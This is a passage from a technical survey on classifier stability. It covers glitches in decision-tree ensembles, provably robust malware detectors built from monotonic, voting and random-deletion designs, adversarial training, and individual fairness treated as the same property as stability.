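The chain argument implies that any classifier with two labels is unstable somewhere near its boundaries, so an unstable input alone isn't evidence of a mistake. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) look for a kind of instability that is harder to excuse. A glitch occurs when a small increase in one feature changes the output and a further small increase changes it back. For example, a university's classifier has a glitch if it rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts an otherwise identical applicant with 8.65. An ordinary cut-off grade also separates very similar applicants, but the decision changes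 only once as the grade rises.

Chandra and colleagues measure a glitch's magnitude using three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, that differ only in one feature, whose value increases from x⁻ to x⁺. They divide the smaller of the two jumps in output by the distance from x⁻ to x⁺. In a model with Lipschitz constant L, the two jumps together can't exceed L times this distance, so the smaller is at most half of that, and the glitch's magnitude is at most L/2. The scores of tree ensembles jump at thresholds, so these models have no finite Lipschitz constant and the bound doesn't apply to them.

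Chandra and colleagues compared glitches with ordinary violations of stability on one standard benchmark. An existing tool found 258 violations around 2,200 test inputs. In 35 cases the training data contained nearby inputs with different labels, so a boundary was expected there. In 137 cases the nearby training inputs all had the same label, and in 86 there were none close enough to judge. On another benchmark model, 389 of 392 violations had nearby training inputs with different labels. The same search found 34 glitches in the first model and 23 in the second, so a developer would have far fewer cases to examine.

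A model that predicts whether a breast lump is malignant shows why glitches matter. One of its features is the average number of dents in the cells' outlines, and more dents usually indicate a higher risk of cancer. When the other features were fixed at one combination of values, the predicted risk dropped sharply and then rose again within a tiny range of this average. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

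Deciding whether a tree ensemble has a glitch is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. Chandra and colleagues' tool, Vikriti, uses an integer program with three copies of the variables, one for each input in the glitch. It found glitches in almost every model they examined and could usually handle ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 in about an hour and a half. Some glitches matched a real pattern in the training data, so not all are errors. The researchers suspect that most arise where training data are scarce, but they have not yet tested this.

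## How can a malware detector be designed to be stable?

A developer can choose a detector whose structure allows a short proof of stability, instead of searching a finished classifier for unstable inputs. Monotonic detectors tolerate any number of changes, as long as every change moves the features in one direction. Voting detectors tolerate changes in any direction, but the changes must be small or affect only a small part of the file.

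### Detectors whose suspicion can only rise

Malware authors can easily add harmless-looking material to a program, but they can't easily remove what the malware needs to function. Monotonic detectors exploit this difference. We write x ≤ x′ when no feature is larger in x than in x′. A score function f is monotonic if x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′), so raising features never lowers the score.

The example tree is not monotonic. It predicts +1, "malicious", for (8, 4), but raising x₂ to 6 changes the prediction to −1. A tree that predicts −1 when x₁ is at most 10 and x₂ is at most 5, and +1 otherwise, would be monotonic.

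Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, give a short proof that monotonicity can protect a detector. Suppose the detector flags a program when its score is at least τ, and an attacker turns a flagged program P into P′. If no permitted change lowers any feature, the proof runs as follows:

1. The features of P′ are at least as high as those of P, so φ(P) ≤ φ(P′).
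2. The score function is monotonic, so f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)).
3. The detector flagged P, so f(φ(P)) ≥ τ, and therefore f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

If the detector flags a program P, it also flags the modified version P′, however many changes the attacker makes and whether or not anyone has tested P. The detector therefore has one-sided stability for all inputs.

A neural network is monotonic if none of its weights is negative and each unit's output rises with its input. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) starts from such a network and then relaxes the restriction to gain accuracy. Standard software can train monotonic boosted trees by limiting the scores allowed on each side of a split.

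### An early monotonic detector

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, started from 13 categories of features that an earlier detector had used. For each, they asked which changes an attacker could make cheaply without breaking the malware. They kept eight categories and dropped the others, including network addresses, which attackers can easily replace. They also redefined several features so that cheap changes could only raise them:

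| Information | Cheap changes | Feature that these changes cannot lower |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Remove a trusted company's signature | 1 if the signature is missing |
| Imported libraries | Add imports, or load a library while running instead of at the start | 1 if the program loads the library in either way |
| Packer, a tool that hides a program's contents | Start using one, or switch to another | 1 if the program uses any packer |
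| Number of files opened | Open more files | 1 if the number is at least 32, with similar features for other powers of two |

Incer and colleagues trained monotonic boosted trees on data from more than a million programs, which VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. To imitate real use, they trained on scans made before a cutoff date and tested on later ones, and repeated this for five dates. On average, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware with a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% with a false positive rate of 0.9%. They interpret the gap of about 13 points as the detection given up for security.

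They recovered most of this loss by running both detectors and flagging a file if either one flagged it. In one version, the combination caught 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotonic part alone caught 56%, and no permitted change can hide the files it caught. An attacker may still be able to hide the other 17%, which only the second detector caught.

The guarantee depends on the judgement that attackers can't easily lower the remaining features. Incer and colleagues concede that a malware author could probably do without an imported library by getting the same functionality another way, though this might not be easy. In the example from Calzavara and colleagues, an attacker replaces a library call with equivalent instructions. This could lower the import feature from 1 to 0, and the proof would then no longer apply. Chen and colleagues, whose training method can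 enforce monotonicity along with other properties, also note that monotonicity doesn't cover every type of evasion.

Microsoft, which credits Incer and colleagues with the proposal, gives a similar reason for using monotonic models. Attackers routinely add features typical of clean files to malware, which cannot help against a monotonic model. The idea also suits detectors that watch a program while it runs. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, the input is a log of the program's actions, and new lines can increase but never decrease the estimated probability that the program is malicious. The detector can therefore raise an alarm as soon as that probability crosses the threshold.

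### Why proportions break the guarantee

The proof fails if the features are proportions. Suppose 20 of the 100 readable characters in a file are percent signs, which the detector treats as suspicious. If the attacker appends 100 letters, the number of percent signs stays at 20, but their share falls from 20% to 10%. The attacker has lowered a feature only by adding material. This can happen because shares add up to 1, so raising one must lower another.

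EMBER, a widely used set of more than 2,000 features of Windows programs, includes histograms that record the share of each character. Gimenez and colleagues therefore compared it with 40 features they selected by hand, such as the number of sections in a file and the number of imported functions. They assume that an attacker without the malware's source code can raise these features but not easily lower them.

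They attacked each detector with eight automated methods on 200 malicious files that it had correctly flagged, limiting each attack to 60 seconds. In the table, resistance is the share of those files that the detector still flagged after every attack. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Hand-picked features: AUC | resistance | EMBER: AUC | resistance |
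|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |

On EMBER, the monotonic network was easier to evade than the ordinary one. This makes sense because lowering a feature can never raise a monotonic detector's score, so an attacker who can lower features can do so without risk.

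With the hand-picked features, the monotonic models resisted every attack, as the proof implies, but so did the ordinary neural network, which had a much higher AUC. Making the network monotonic lowered its AUC by 21 points and brought no visible benefit in this test. However, resisting every attack on 200 files is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 1.5%, and a stronger attack might succeed against the ordinary network. The proof rules this out for the monotonic network if the assumption about the features is correct.

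### Adding up interchangeable calls

Some changes to a program lower one feature and raise another by the same amount. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of two Windows functions, CreateFile and CreateFileEx, that an attacker can use interchangeably. If a program calls CreateFile three times, replacing one call changes the two counts from (3, 0) to (2, 1). A monotonic detector that uses the counts as separate features is not guaranteed to be stable under this change, because the first count has fallen. But their sum is still 3, so a detector that uses only the sum is unaffected.

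Their detector, ERDALT, learns such sums from examples of attacks. For each change, they compute the difference δ between the feature vectors of the changed and the original program, which is (−1, +1) in the example. ERDALT then has two parts:

- A linear layer L forms weighted sums of the original features. Training pushes it towards weights for which no sum falls under any of the known changes, so that L(δ) ≥ 0 for every δ.
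- A monotonic neural network computes the score from these sums.

In the example, CreateFile has weight a and CreateFileEx has weight b, so the sum changes by b − a when the attacker replaces CreateFile with CreateFileEx. The sum must not fall, so b must be at least a. If the attacker can also make the reverse replacement, a must be at least b, so the weights must be equal.

The linearity of L gives a proof that covers any sequence of known changes. If the changes add δ₁, …, δₙ to the features, the sums change by L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ). No term is negative, so no sum falls, and because the network is monotonic, its score can't fall either.

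This proof requires a finite list of possible differences δ, all known during training. A given change must therefore affect the features of every program in the same way, or in one of a limited number of ways. The side effects that Pierazzi and colleagues describe can violate this condition. Features that are proportions can also violate it, because adding 100 letters changes the proportions in a short file more than in a long one. Gimenez and colleagues therefore describe ERDALT as empirically robust, not certified.

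They gave each defence 1,033 examples of attacks to learn from. The next table shows the results on EMBER features.

| Detector | AUC | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network without defence | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Linear layer, but no monotonicity | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| Monotonicity, but no linear layer | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT (both) | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Random forest using only features that no example attack lowered | 95.2% | 100% |

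Monotonicity helped only in combination with the linear layer. ERDALT let 8 of the 200 files through, compared with 36 for the undefended network, and its AUC was slightly higher. But the random forest in the last row did better on both measures with a much simpler method, which discards every feature that an example attack had lowered. All the attacks came from one software package, so the experiment doesn't show how either detector would perform on kinds of change missing from its examples.

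### Does every stable detector have a monotonic form?

Gimenez and colleagues also claim that every robust detector is monotonic once its features are processed in the right way. If this is true, developers can consider only monotonic detectors without excluding any robust ones, as long as they can find the right features.

The claim is correct for the detector's verdicts but not for its scores. The definition of robustness requires only that if a program scores at least τ, every permitted version of it also scores at least τ. But the proof ranks programs by score and assumes that no permitted change lowers the score. Suppose τ is 0.5 and a permitted change lowers a program's score from 0.9 to 0.7. The detector still flags the program, so the change fits the definition but violates the assumption. No processing of the features can fix this, because if permitted changes could only raise the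 processed features, and the score could only rise with them, the score could not have fallen.

The claim holds if the detector's verdict is used instead of its score. The verdict becomes a single new feature that is 1 if the detector flags the program and 0 otherwise. Because the detector is robust, no permitted change lowers this feature from 1 to 0. A detector that outputs the feature unchanged is monotonic. But computing the feature requires running the original detector, so the result doesn't help anyone find a robust detector.

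### Letting parts of a file vote

A voting detector doesn't need any assumption about the direction of changes. It cuts a file into windows, classifies each window separately and takes the majority verdict. Suppose it classifies 15 of a file's 20 windows as malicious and 5 as benign. An attacker who overwrites one stretch of the file, called a patch, can change the verdicts only for the windows that the patch touches. If the patch touches at most four windows, the worst result is 11 malicious to 9 benign, and the detector still flags the file.

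Each changed vote reduces the lead by two, since one side loses a vote and the other gains it. If the attacker can reach at most Δ windows, the verdict is therefore safe when

**votes for the winner > votes for the other label + 2Δ.**

In the example, 15 is more than 5 + 2 × 4 = 13. A patch of p bytes touches at most Δ = ⌈p/w⌉ + 1 windows of w bytes each, where ⌈p/w⌉ is p/w rounded up. The 1 is added because the patch may start in the middle of a window. If the file is 2 megabytes, each of the 20 windows has about 100 kilobytes, so no patch of up to about 300 kilobytes can change the verdict.

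*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The network was trained to classify single windows from files of up to 2 megabytes. The table shows how many test files the detector classified correctly and, of these, how many had a verdict that the formula proved safe from a patch no longer than one window. Ties count as malware.

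| Windows | Window size | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary MalConv) | 2 MB | 98.6% | none |
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.2% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.8% | 40.9% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.2% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.2% | 54.0% |

Accuracy falls with smaller windows because a single window is less likely to contain enough evidence. The certified figures in different rows are not directly comparable because the patch shrinks with the window. With four windows, the method can't certify any harmless file, because a patch that touches two of them can force a tie. It can certify malware only when all four votes are for malware.

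### Do real attacks fit into one patch?

The guarantee covers attacks that change a single contiguous part of the file. Saha and colleagues tested nine published attacks and judged that only four do this. Of the other five, three change several separate places and two rewrite code throughout the file.

The condition is also unreliable when bytes are inserted anywhere except the end of a file. Inserting bytes near the start, for example, pushes everything after them further back and changes the contents of all later windows, even those far from the insertion. The formula for Δ doesn't count these windows, so it is reliable only for overwriting bytes and for appending them at the end. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) treats insertions as a separate type of attack and derives certificates for both patches and insertions.

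In practice, voting helped well beyond what the guarantee covers. Appended bytes hid 82.5% of malicious files from ordinary MalConv, but only 10% from the four-window version and 7% from the eight-window version. An attack called Disp, which moves pieces of code around, succeeded 89.5% of the time against MalConv and 1% to 42% of the time against the voting detectors, depending on the number of windows. Extending the file's header was more effective, succeeding up to 72% of the time against one voting detector. With 16 or more windows, no attack that used full knowledge of the detector succeeded more than about 5% of the time.

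### Deleting bytes at random

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) object in *RS-Del* that many published attacks don't fit into a single patch. They instead measure changes by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one file into another. The edits can be anywhere in the file.

Their detector makes many shortened copies of a file by deleting each byte with a fixed probability q, for example 99.5%. MalConv classifies every copy, and the majority decides. To see why this protects the verdict, suppose that an attacker substitutes r bytes, and apply the same random deletions to the original and the changed file. With probability qʳ, the deletions remove all r substituted bytes, and the two shortened copies are then identical. If a share μ of the original's copies vote for the winning label, the corresponding share μ′ for the changed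 file satisfies

**μ′ ≥ μ − (1 − qʳ).**

The verdict is safe as long as the right-hand side is at least one half. If q is 0.995 and μ is 0.9, the verdict is safe for up to 101 substitutions. Even if all the copies agree, the limit is only 138. Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound covers insertions and deletions.

The detector can't examine every possible copy, so it uses 1,000 random copies to choose the verdict and then another 4,000 to estimate μ. Each certificate therefore holds with 95% probability, whereas the count of window votes is exact. The next table shows the results for one of the two datasets, where the radius is the number of edits the certificate covers.

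| Deletion probability | Accuracy | Median radius | Highest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 98.9% | none | none |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

With a deletion probability of 99.5%, the detector was correct and certified against 128 edits on 91% of the test files. The median certified radius is almost as high as the formula allows, so a more confident classifier would hardly improve it. A larger radius requires deleting more bytes, which lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell more on the second dataset, from 98.9% to 86.9% at a deletion probability of 99%.

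The method is also slow. Certifying about 14,000 test files at a deletion probability of 95% took 65 hours, while classifying them with ordinary MalConv took 5 minutes. Huang and colleagues had not optimised their code for speed.

### How far 128 bytes go

The median certified radius is 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of a file. Two published attacks that edit file headers typically change fewer than 128 bytes, so the certificates cover many such cases. Other attacks change tens of kilobytes or several megabytes. The detector has no guarantee against these larger attacks, but it was harder to evade than ordinary MalConv in four out of six tests. For example, the success rate of the Disp attack fell by 20 percentage points.

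The set of certified changes is also too wide in one respect, because most random edits break a program. Huang and colleagues argue that this does no harm, since a guarantee for a larger set is merely stronger than necessary, but this is true only if the extra files have the same correct label. They make the same point about language elsewhere in the paper, noting that "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" differ by one word, so a sentiment classifier should not be stable under every such change. A small addition can also make a harmless program malicious, as with the text editor that gained a hidden command, and a certificate for the harmless program would then guarantee the wrong verdict for the malicious one.

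A different voting threshold reduces this problem. If 5% of the votes are enough to flag a file, the median radius rises from 137 to 578 bytes for malware and falls to 10 bytes for harmless files. To prevent extra false alarms, Huang and colleagues made MalConv stricter in classifying the copies, which kept the false positive rate at 0.5%. The detector still missed about 7% of malware. This version comes close to one-sided stability.

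### Voting on altered features

In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) randomly change the feature vector instead of the file. They divide the EMBER features into groups of about 50 and create 50 altered copies of the vector. In each copy, they set a random 20% of the groups to zero and add random noise to 10% of the remaining features. Boosted trees classify each copy, and the detector outputs the majority label.

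The votes are used to calculate a radius R within which the verdict is supposed to be stable. In the worked example, the detector classifies 90 of 100 copies as malicious. Allowing for chance, the estimated lower bound on the true share is 0.78, which gives a radius of about 0.23 for noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The radius is a straight-line distance between feature vectors and has no fixed relation to changes in a program. If one feature is the number of sections in the file, adding one section moves the vector by at least 1, far beyond the radius, unless the features have been rescaled.

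A more basic problem is that the certificate can give a false guarantee, because Giri and colleagues leave most features without noise. The formula for the radius comes from earlier work on images, which adds noise to every feature in every copy.

Suppose a classifier votes "malicious" whenever one feature exceeds 5, and a file has a value of 5.001 for that feature. The feature is untouched in 72% of copies, set to zero in 20% and noisy in 8%, so about 76% of the copies vote "malicious". This gives a radius of about 0.2 even if the share is known exactly. But lowering the feature by 0.002 reverses the vote of every copy in which it is untouched, which changes the verdict. The trained model probably doesn't depend so heavily on one feature, but a certificate has to rule out such cases.

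The experiments don't show much protection against real rewrites either. Giri and colleagues rewrote malware with PyMetaEngine, which changes a program's machine code but not its behaviour. The unprotected detector still caught 99.80% of the rewritten files and the voting detector caught 99.86%, so the attack was too weak to distinguish them. The detectors differed clearly only when they also added artificial noise to the feature vectors. With noise in 40% of the groups, the unprotected detector caught 84.1% and the voting detector 99.6%. But the voting detector had been trained on similar noise, and a randomly altered vector may not correspond to any working program.

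### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack their own detector and teach it to recognise the results. They look for parameters θ that make the detector's errors small even after the worst permitted change to each training file:

**minimise over θ the sum, over all training files xᵢ, of the largest loss(g_θ(z), yᵢ) for any z in A(xᵢ).**

The loss measures how far the prediction for z is from the correct label yᵢ. If developers could find the worst change exactly, a low loss would prove robustness on the training files. In practice, they use the changes an attack program finds, so a low loss proves nothing about changes the program missed.

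According to *REPLICANT* (2026), adversarial training is one of the few defences that have consistently worked in tests. In the experiments by Gimenez and colleagues, detectors trained this way resisted about 95% of attacks, roughly as many as with ERDALT. An adversarially trained random forest and boosted trees both reached an AUC of 97.6%, the highest among the defended detectors. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) also reports that adding correctly labelled attack samples to the training data made evasion rarer on two datasets. However, the available attack programs had trouble evading more advanced detectors at all, so low evasion rates may partly reflect weak attacks.

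Training a detector on attack samples often doesn't protect it against attacks that were absent from training, and it can make the detector less accurate. Saha and colleagues cite a study in which training against one attack reduced the share of malware detected to between 84% and 90%. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) cites earlier work in which retraining on attack samples sharply increased false alarms. It instead trains a detector to be provably robust to small changes in a PDF's internal structure, and reports that this also made larger attacks harder.

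*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors, including voting detectors with certificates, on the same data. It measured their accuracy at first use and on files collected five years later, their resistance to attacks, and their speed. Detectors based on hand-designed features did best on almost all of these measures. Most neural networks that read raw bytes did well only on accuracy at first use.

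The researchers set most detectors to a false positive rate of 1%, but did not adjust the certified ones because changing their output might invalidate the certificates. This makes certified detectors harder to use in products that must keep false alarms rare. Detectors that use voting can avoid this problem, though. Huang and colleagues kept their detector's false positive rate at 0.5% by adjusting the classifier that judges the copies, which leaves the proof intact.

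## When is fairness the same property as stability?

Malware detectors have to withstand people who rewrite malware, while a bank that uses a classifier to decide on loans worries that two applicants who deserve the same answer may get different ones. Researchers have defined this kind of fairness in several ways, and one family of definitions is the same property as stability, but with a different manipulation set.

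### Treating similar people similarly

Individual fairness is the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned it into a formula. They assume a distance d(x, y) between 0 and 1 that measures how much two people differ for the task at hand, such as repaying a loan. Their classifier M gives each person a probability for every possible answer and then draws the answer at random. It is fair if

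**D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for any two people x and y,**

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If the only answers are yes and no, D is the difference between the two chances of a yes. For example, if two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance of a loan, the other's chance must lie between 50% and 70%.

The random draw lets useful classifiers satisfy the condition. Without it, D would be 0 for two people with the same answer and 1 for two people with different answers, so any two people less than 1 apart would need the same answer. If chains of similar people linked everybody, everybody would then need the same answer, as happens with chains of small changes in security. With random answers, the chance of a loan can rise gradually with creditworthiness. But two identical applicants may get different answers, even though they have the same chance.

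In *Fairness Testing* (2017), Galhotra, Brun and Meliou proposed a simpler criterion that needs no distance measure. A classifier causally discriminates if two inputs that differ only in sensitive features, such as race or sex, get different outputs. The discrimination is called causal because a tester can detect it by experiment, changing one feature, leaving the rest alone and checking whether the output changes. The causal discrimination score is the share of all possible inputs for which some change to the sensitive features alters the output. Their tool, Themis, estimates this score from randomly generated inputs.

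*Machine learning fairness notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes individual fairness as a generalisation of causal discrimination. Causal discrimination covers only people who are identical apart from the sensitive features, while individual fairness can also cover people who differ slightly in age or income.

### The identity with stability

The link to stability comes from Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021), in *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*. They simplify Dwork and colleagues' condition in two ways. Their classifier g gives definite labels instead of probabilities, and two people are either similar or not, for instance because their distance is at most some threshold. The condition for one person x is then:

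**g is fair on x if g(z) = g(x) for every z that is similar to x.**

Let A(x) be the set of everyone similar to x. The fairness condition becomes g(z) = g(x) for every z in A(x), which is the definition of stability. A classifier is fair on x exactly when it is stable on x for this A(x). For causal discrimination, A(x) contains x and every version of x with other values for the sensitive features. With two yes-or-no sensitive features, A(x) has four members, including x.

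The proof is just a substitution, but it lets developers check fairness with tools built for security. Ranzato and colleagues used Silva, the verifier that splits boxes of inputs until each has a single label. The bank doesn't need a verifier to check a single applicant and one yes-or-no feature, because it can run the classifier twice, once with each value of the feature. A verifier is useful when "similar" allows small differences in numerical features, or when the guarantee must cover people nobody has tested.

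Both fields use the same formula, but its meaning differs in several ways, most obviously because fairness involves no attacker. A malware author searches for a rewrite that evades detection, so a single unstable file can do damage however rare it is. Loan applicants don't search for inputs that the classifier will approve, so the concern is how many people are affected and who they are. Average results on realistic data are therefore more informative about fairness than about security.

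Fairness also doesn't require a correct prediction, so it corresponds to stability, not robustness. A classifier that wrongly refuses a loan to an applicant and to everyone similar is fair to that applicant by this definition. But because the definition ignores the recorded labels, it remains usable when past prejudice has distorted them.

Finally, A(x) in security should contain only changes that preserve the correct label, but fairness has no such restriction. For example, a law against pricing insurance by sex applies even if men and women have different accident rates. Requiring the classifier to treat two people alike is then a decision about how it should behave, whatever the true labels are.

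### A false alarm from categories

Verifiers that work with boxes handle categories such as marital status poorly. Developers usually convert these to numbers by one-hot encoding, which turns a feature with k categories into k features, exactly one of which is 1 while the rest are 0. If the categories are "married" and "single", a married person becomes (1, 0) and a single person (0, 1).

To check that marital status doesn't affect a prediction, a box verifier lets the two numbers that encode it, one for married and one for single, each range from 0 to 1. This box includes (0, 0), a person who is neither married nor single. A tree that approves anyone with a 1 for either number and rejects everyone else would approve every real applicant, but the verifier would report it as unfair because it rejects (0, 0).

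Ranzato and colleagues repair this by adding two constraints to Silva. Each of the k numbers must be 0 or 1, and they must add up to 1. These constraints exclude every impossible vector. In the example, only (1, 0) and (0, 1) remain, so the verifier can prove that the tree is fair. Malware detection has the same difficulty with feature vectors that belong to no program, but it is hard to say which vectors those are.

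In Ranzato and colleagues' example, two trees disagree about an impossible input like (0, 0). But the trees also give the two real categories different labels, so the warning is justified even though the input that triggers it does not describe a real person.

### Training fair trees

Because fairness is stability, a method that trains stable trees can also train fair ones. Ranzato and colleagues adapted a genetic algorithm to do this and called it FATT. FATT keeps a population of 32 decision trees and scores each by a weighted sum of its accuracy and fairness on the training data. It then creates new trees by swapping branches between high-scoring ones and making random changes, and repeats this many times.

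The table compares single FATT trees with ordinary random forests on five public datasets. Two people counted as similar if they differed only slightly in certain numerical features, or only in certain categories, such as sex in the Adult dataset and race in COMPAS. The table gives the share of test inputs on which each classifier was fair when both kinds of difference were allowed.

| Dataset | Accuracy: forest | FATT | Fairness: forest | FATT | Leaves in FATT tree |
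|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 82.8% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 43 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 66.6% | 64.1% | 30.9% | 86.0% | 75 |
| Crime (US communities) | 81.0% | 79.5% | 32.1% | 75.2% | 11 |
| German (credit risk) | 76.5% | 72.0% | 90.0% | 99.5% | 2 |
| Health (mortality) | 85.3% | 77.9% | 2.9% | 97.0% | 84 |

The researchers summarise the gain as 35% to 45% more fairness for 3.6% less accuracy, meaning average changes in percentage points. Fairness rose by 44 points when both categorical and numerical differences counted, by 35 points for categorical differences alone and by 32 points for numerical differences alone. For categorical differences alone, FATT trees were fair on essentially every test input. A developer could achieve the same by deleting the sensitive columns, so the results for numerical differences are more informative about the method.

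The 3.6-point drop understates the loss of accuracy, because some of the datasets have many more examples of one label than the other. On Adult, a classifier that always predicts the more common label is 75.4% accurate and perfectly fair. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on the two labels, so any constant classifier scores 50%. By this measure, the average fell from 72.9% to 66.3%. On German, the FATT tree scored only 52.5%. It has just two leaves, so it applies a single test and is close to a constant classifier.

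Smaller trees also accounted for almost half of the difference in fairness between ordinary trees and FATT trees. When the researchers trained ordinary trees with the depth and leaf size that FATT had found, average fairness rose from 52.3% to 70.0%, while accuracy fell by less than one point. Small trees have fewer thresholds, so fewer people are close to one. They are also quicker to check. On Crime, Silva took about two seconds per community for the random forest and 0.07 milliseconds for the FATT tree.

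### Turning unstable regions into rules

These percentages cover only the people in the test set, and a minority group may hardly appear there. In their 2022 fairness work, Calzavara and colleagues therefore look for guarantees that hold for all possible inputs. They reuse their map of a classifier's unstable regions, which they had computed from the trees alone for security purposes. The "attacker" now controls only the sensitive features but can give them any value. Wherever this attacker cannot change the prediction, the classifier does not causally discriminate.

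Calzavara and colleagues consider it too strict to require fairness over the whole input space, as with stability against attackers. They note that only 2 of 40 models passed an earlier verifier with this requirement. Guarantees for part of the space are easier to obtain and can still be useful. For instance, a bank might prove that sex makes no difference to its model's decision for any applicant who earns more than $4,000 a month.

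The map is a list of boxes that may contain discrimination, which is hard for people to read. The algorithm therefore describes the space outside the boxes with short rules. In the researchers' example there are two features and two boxes:

- Box 1: x₁ above 1 and at most 5, x₂ above 3 and at most 8.
- Box 2: x₁ above 4 and at most 7, x₂ above 2 and at most 6.

An input is outside a box if it lies beyond at least one of the box's four sides, so the two boxes give eight simple conditions to try. Four of them, x₁ ≤ 1, x₁ > 7, x₂ ≤ 2 and x₂ > 8, each rule out both boxes, so they become rules immediately.

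The other four, x₁ > 5, x₂ ≤ 3, x₁ ≤ 4 and x₂ > 6, each rule out only one box. The algorithm combines them in pairs:

| Combination | Overlaps a box? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 5 and x₂ > 6 | no | new rule |
| x₁ ≤ 4 and x₂ ≤ 3 | no | new rule |
| x₁ > 5 and x₂ ≤ 3 | box 2 | no rule |
| x₁ ≤ 4 and x₂ > 6 | box 1 | no rule |

The two remaining pairs are impossible, since no number is both above 5 and at most 4. Together, the six rules cover everything outside the two boxes. If x₁ is an applicant's years in the current job and x₂ is the size of the loan in thousands of dollars, the first new rule means sex makes no difference for applicants with more than five years in the job who ask for more than $6,000.

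With more features, the algorithm goes on to combinations of three conditions, then four, and so on. Every rule it produces is sound, so a developer can stop it at any time. If it runs to the end, the rules cover everything outside the boxes. But the boxes may be too large, leaving some fair regions without a rule.

### Test data and random inputs

Calzavara and colleagues trained random forests on Adult, German and Health, with sex as the sensitive feature. They counted how many test inputs, and how many of 100,000 random inputs, fell inside the boxes. The table shows the results for their largest forests, which had 13 trees of depth 6. The last two columns are upper limits, because a box may contain inputs that don't suffer discrimination.

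| Dataset | Accuracy | Test inputs possibly affected | Random inputs possibly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.0% | 0.6% | 23.5% |
| German | 73.0% | 37.5% | 48.6% |
| Health | 81.0% | 2.0% | 25.9% |

On Adult, changing a person's sex can change the forest's prediction for at most about 50 of some 9,000 people in the test set, but for up to 23.5% of random inputs. A test on the available data would therefore have made the forest look nearly free of discrimination. But many random inputs combine values that rarely occur together in real people, and no attacker will seek them out. The 23.5% is a reason to examine the forest again if the bank starts serving a different population, not an estimate of how many future applicants will suffer discrimination.

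That excuse does not apply to the German dataset. Up to 75 of its 200 test applicants could get a different credit rating if their sex changed. The forest is also only a little more accurate than always predicting the more common label, which would be right about 70% of the time.

In the test sets, a few short rules covered most of the people for whom a proof was possible. The ten most useful rules covered around 90% of them in Adult and Health, and the top 20 covered 80% in German. On random inputs from Adult, 20 rules covered only about 30%. The highest-ranked rule for German credit is that the forest's rating never depends on sex for people with no checking account, savings of a known size and no other instalment plans. Another rule covers people with a poor credit history, no checking account and no other instalment plans who ask for a small loan.

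Limiting rules to six conditions kept the analysis to 30 minutes for Adult, five minutes for German and 13 seconds for Health. These forests are small, and the analysis time grows exponentially with forest size.

### Equal rates for groups are a different demand

Many fairness criteria compare groups instead of individuals. The best known is statistical parity, which requires, for example, that the bank approve the same share of women and men. A classifier can satisfy it and still be unfair to many individuals. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants and runs its classifier on each of them twice, once as a woman and once as a man:

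| Applicants | Answer as a woman | Answer as a man |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | yes | yes |
| 10 | yes | no |
| 10 | no | yes |
| 40 | no | no |

The approval rate is 50% for either sex, so the rates show no discrimination. But the classifier's decisions for 20 of the 100 applicants depend on their sex, so it is unstable on all 20 and its causal discrimination score is 20%.

Galhotra and colleagues found a real case of this. They tested 20 classifiers of income or credit risk, 12 of which researchers had designed to avoid discrimination. One was a decision tree for census data, trained to be fair with respect to gender. Its rates for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing gender alone altered the output for 11.27% of inputs. The same tree also discriminated by race, since changing race alone altered the output for 38.4% of inputs.

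They also prove that the difference in rates never exceeds the causal score when every possible input counts equally. In the table, if *a* applicants lose their approval when their sex changes from female to male and *b* gain it, the rates differ by |*a* − *b*| out of 100, while the causal score is *a* + *b* out of 100. The difference in rates can't be larger because opposite changes cancel in it, whereas the causal score counts them all. In a few of the measurements, the difference in rates was slightly higher than the causal score (8.9% against 7.2% in one case), presumably because Themis estimates both from samples.

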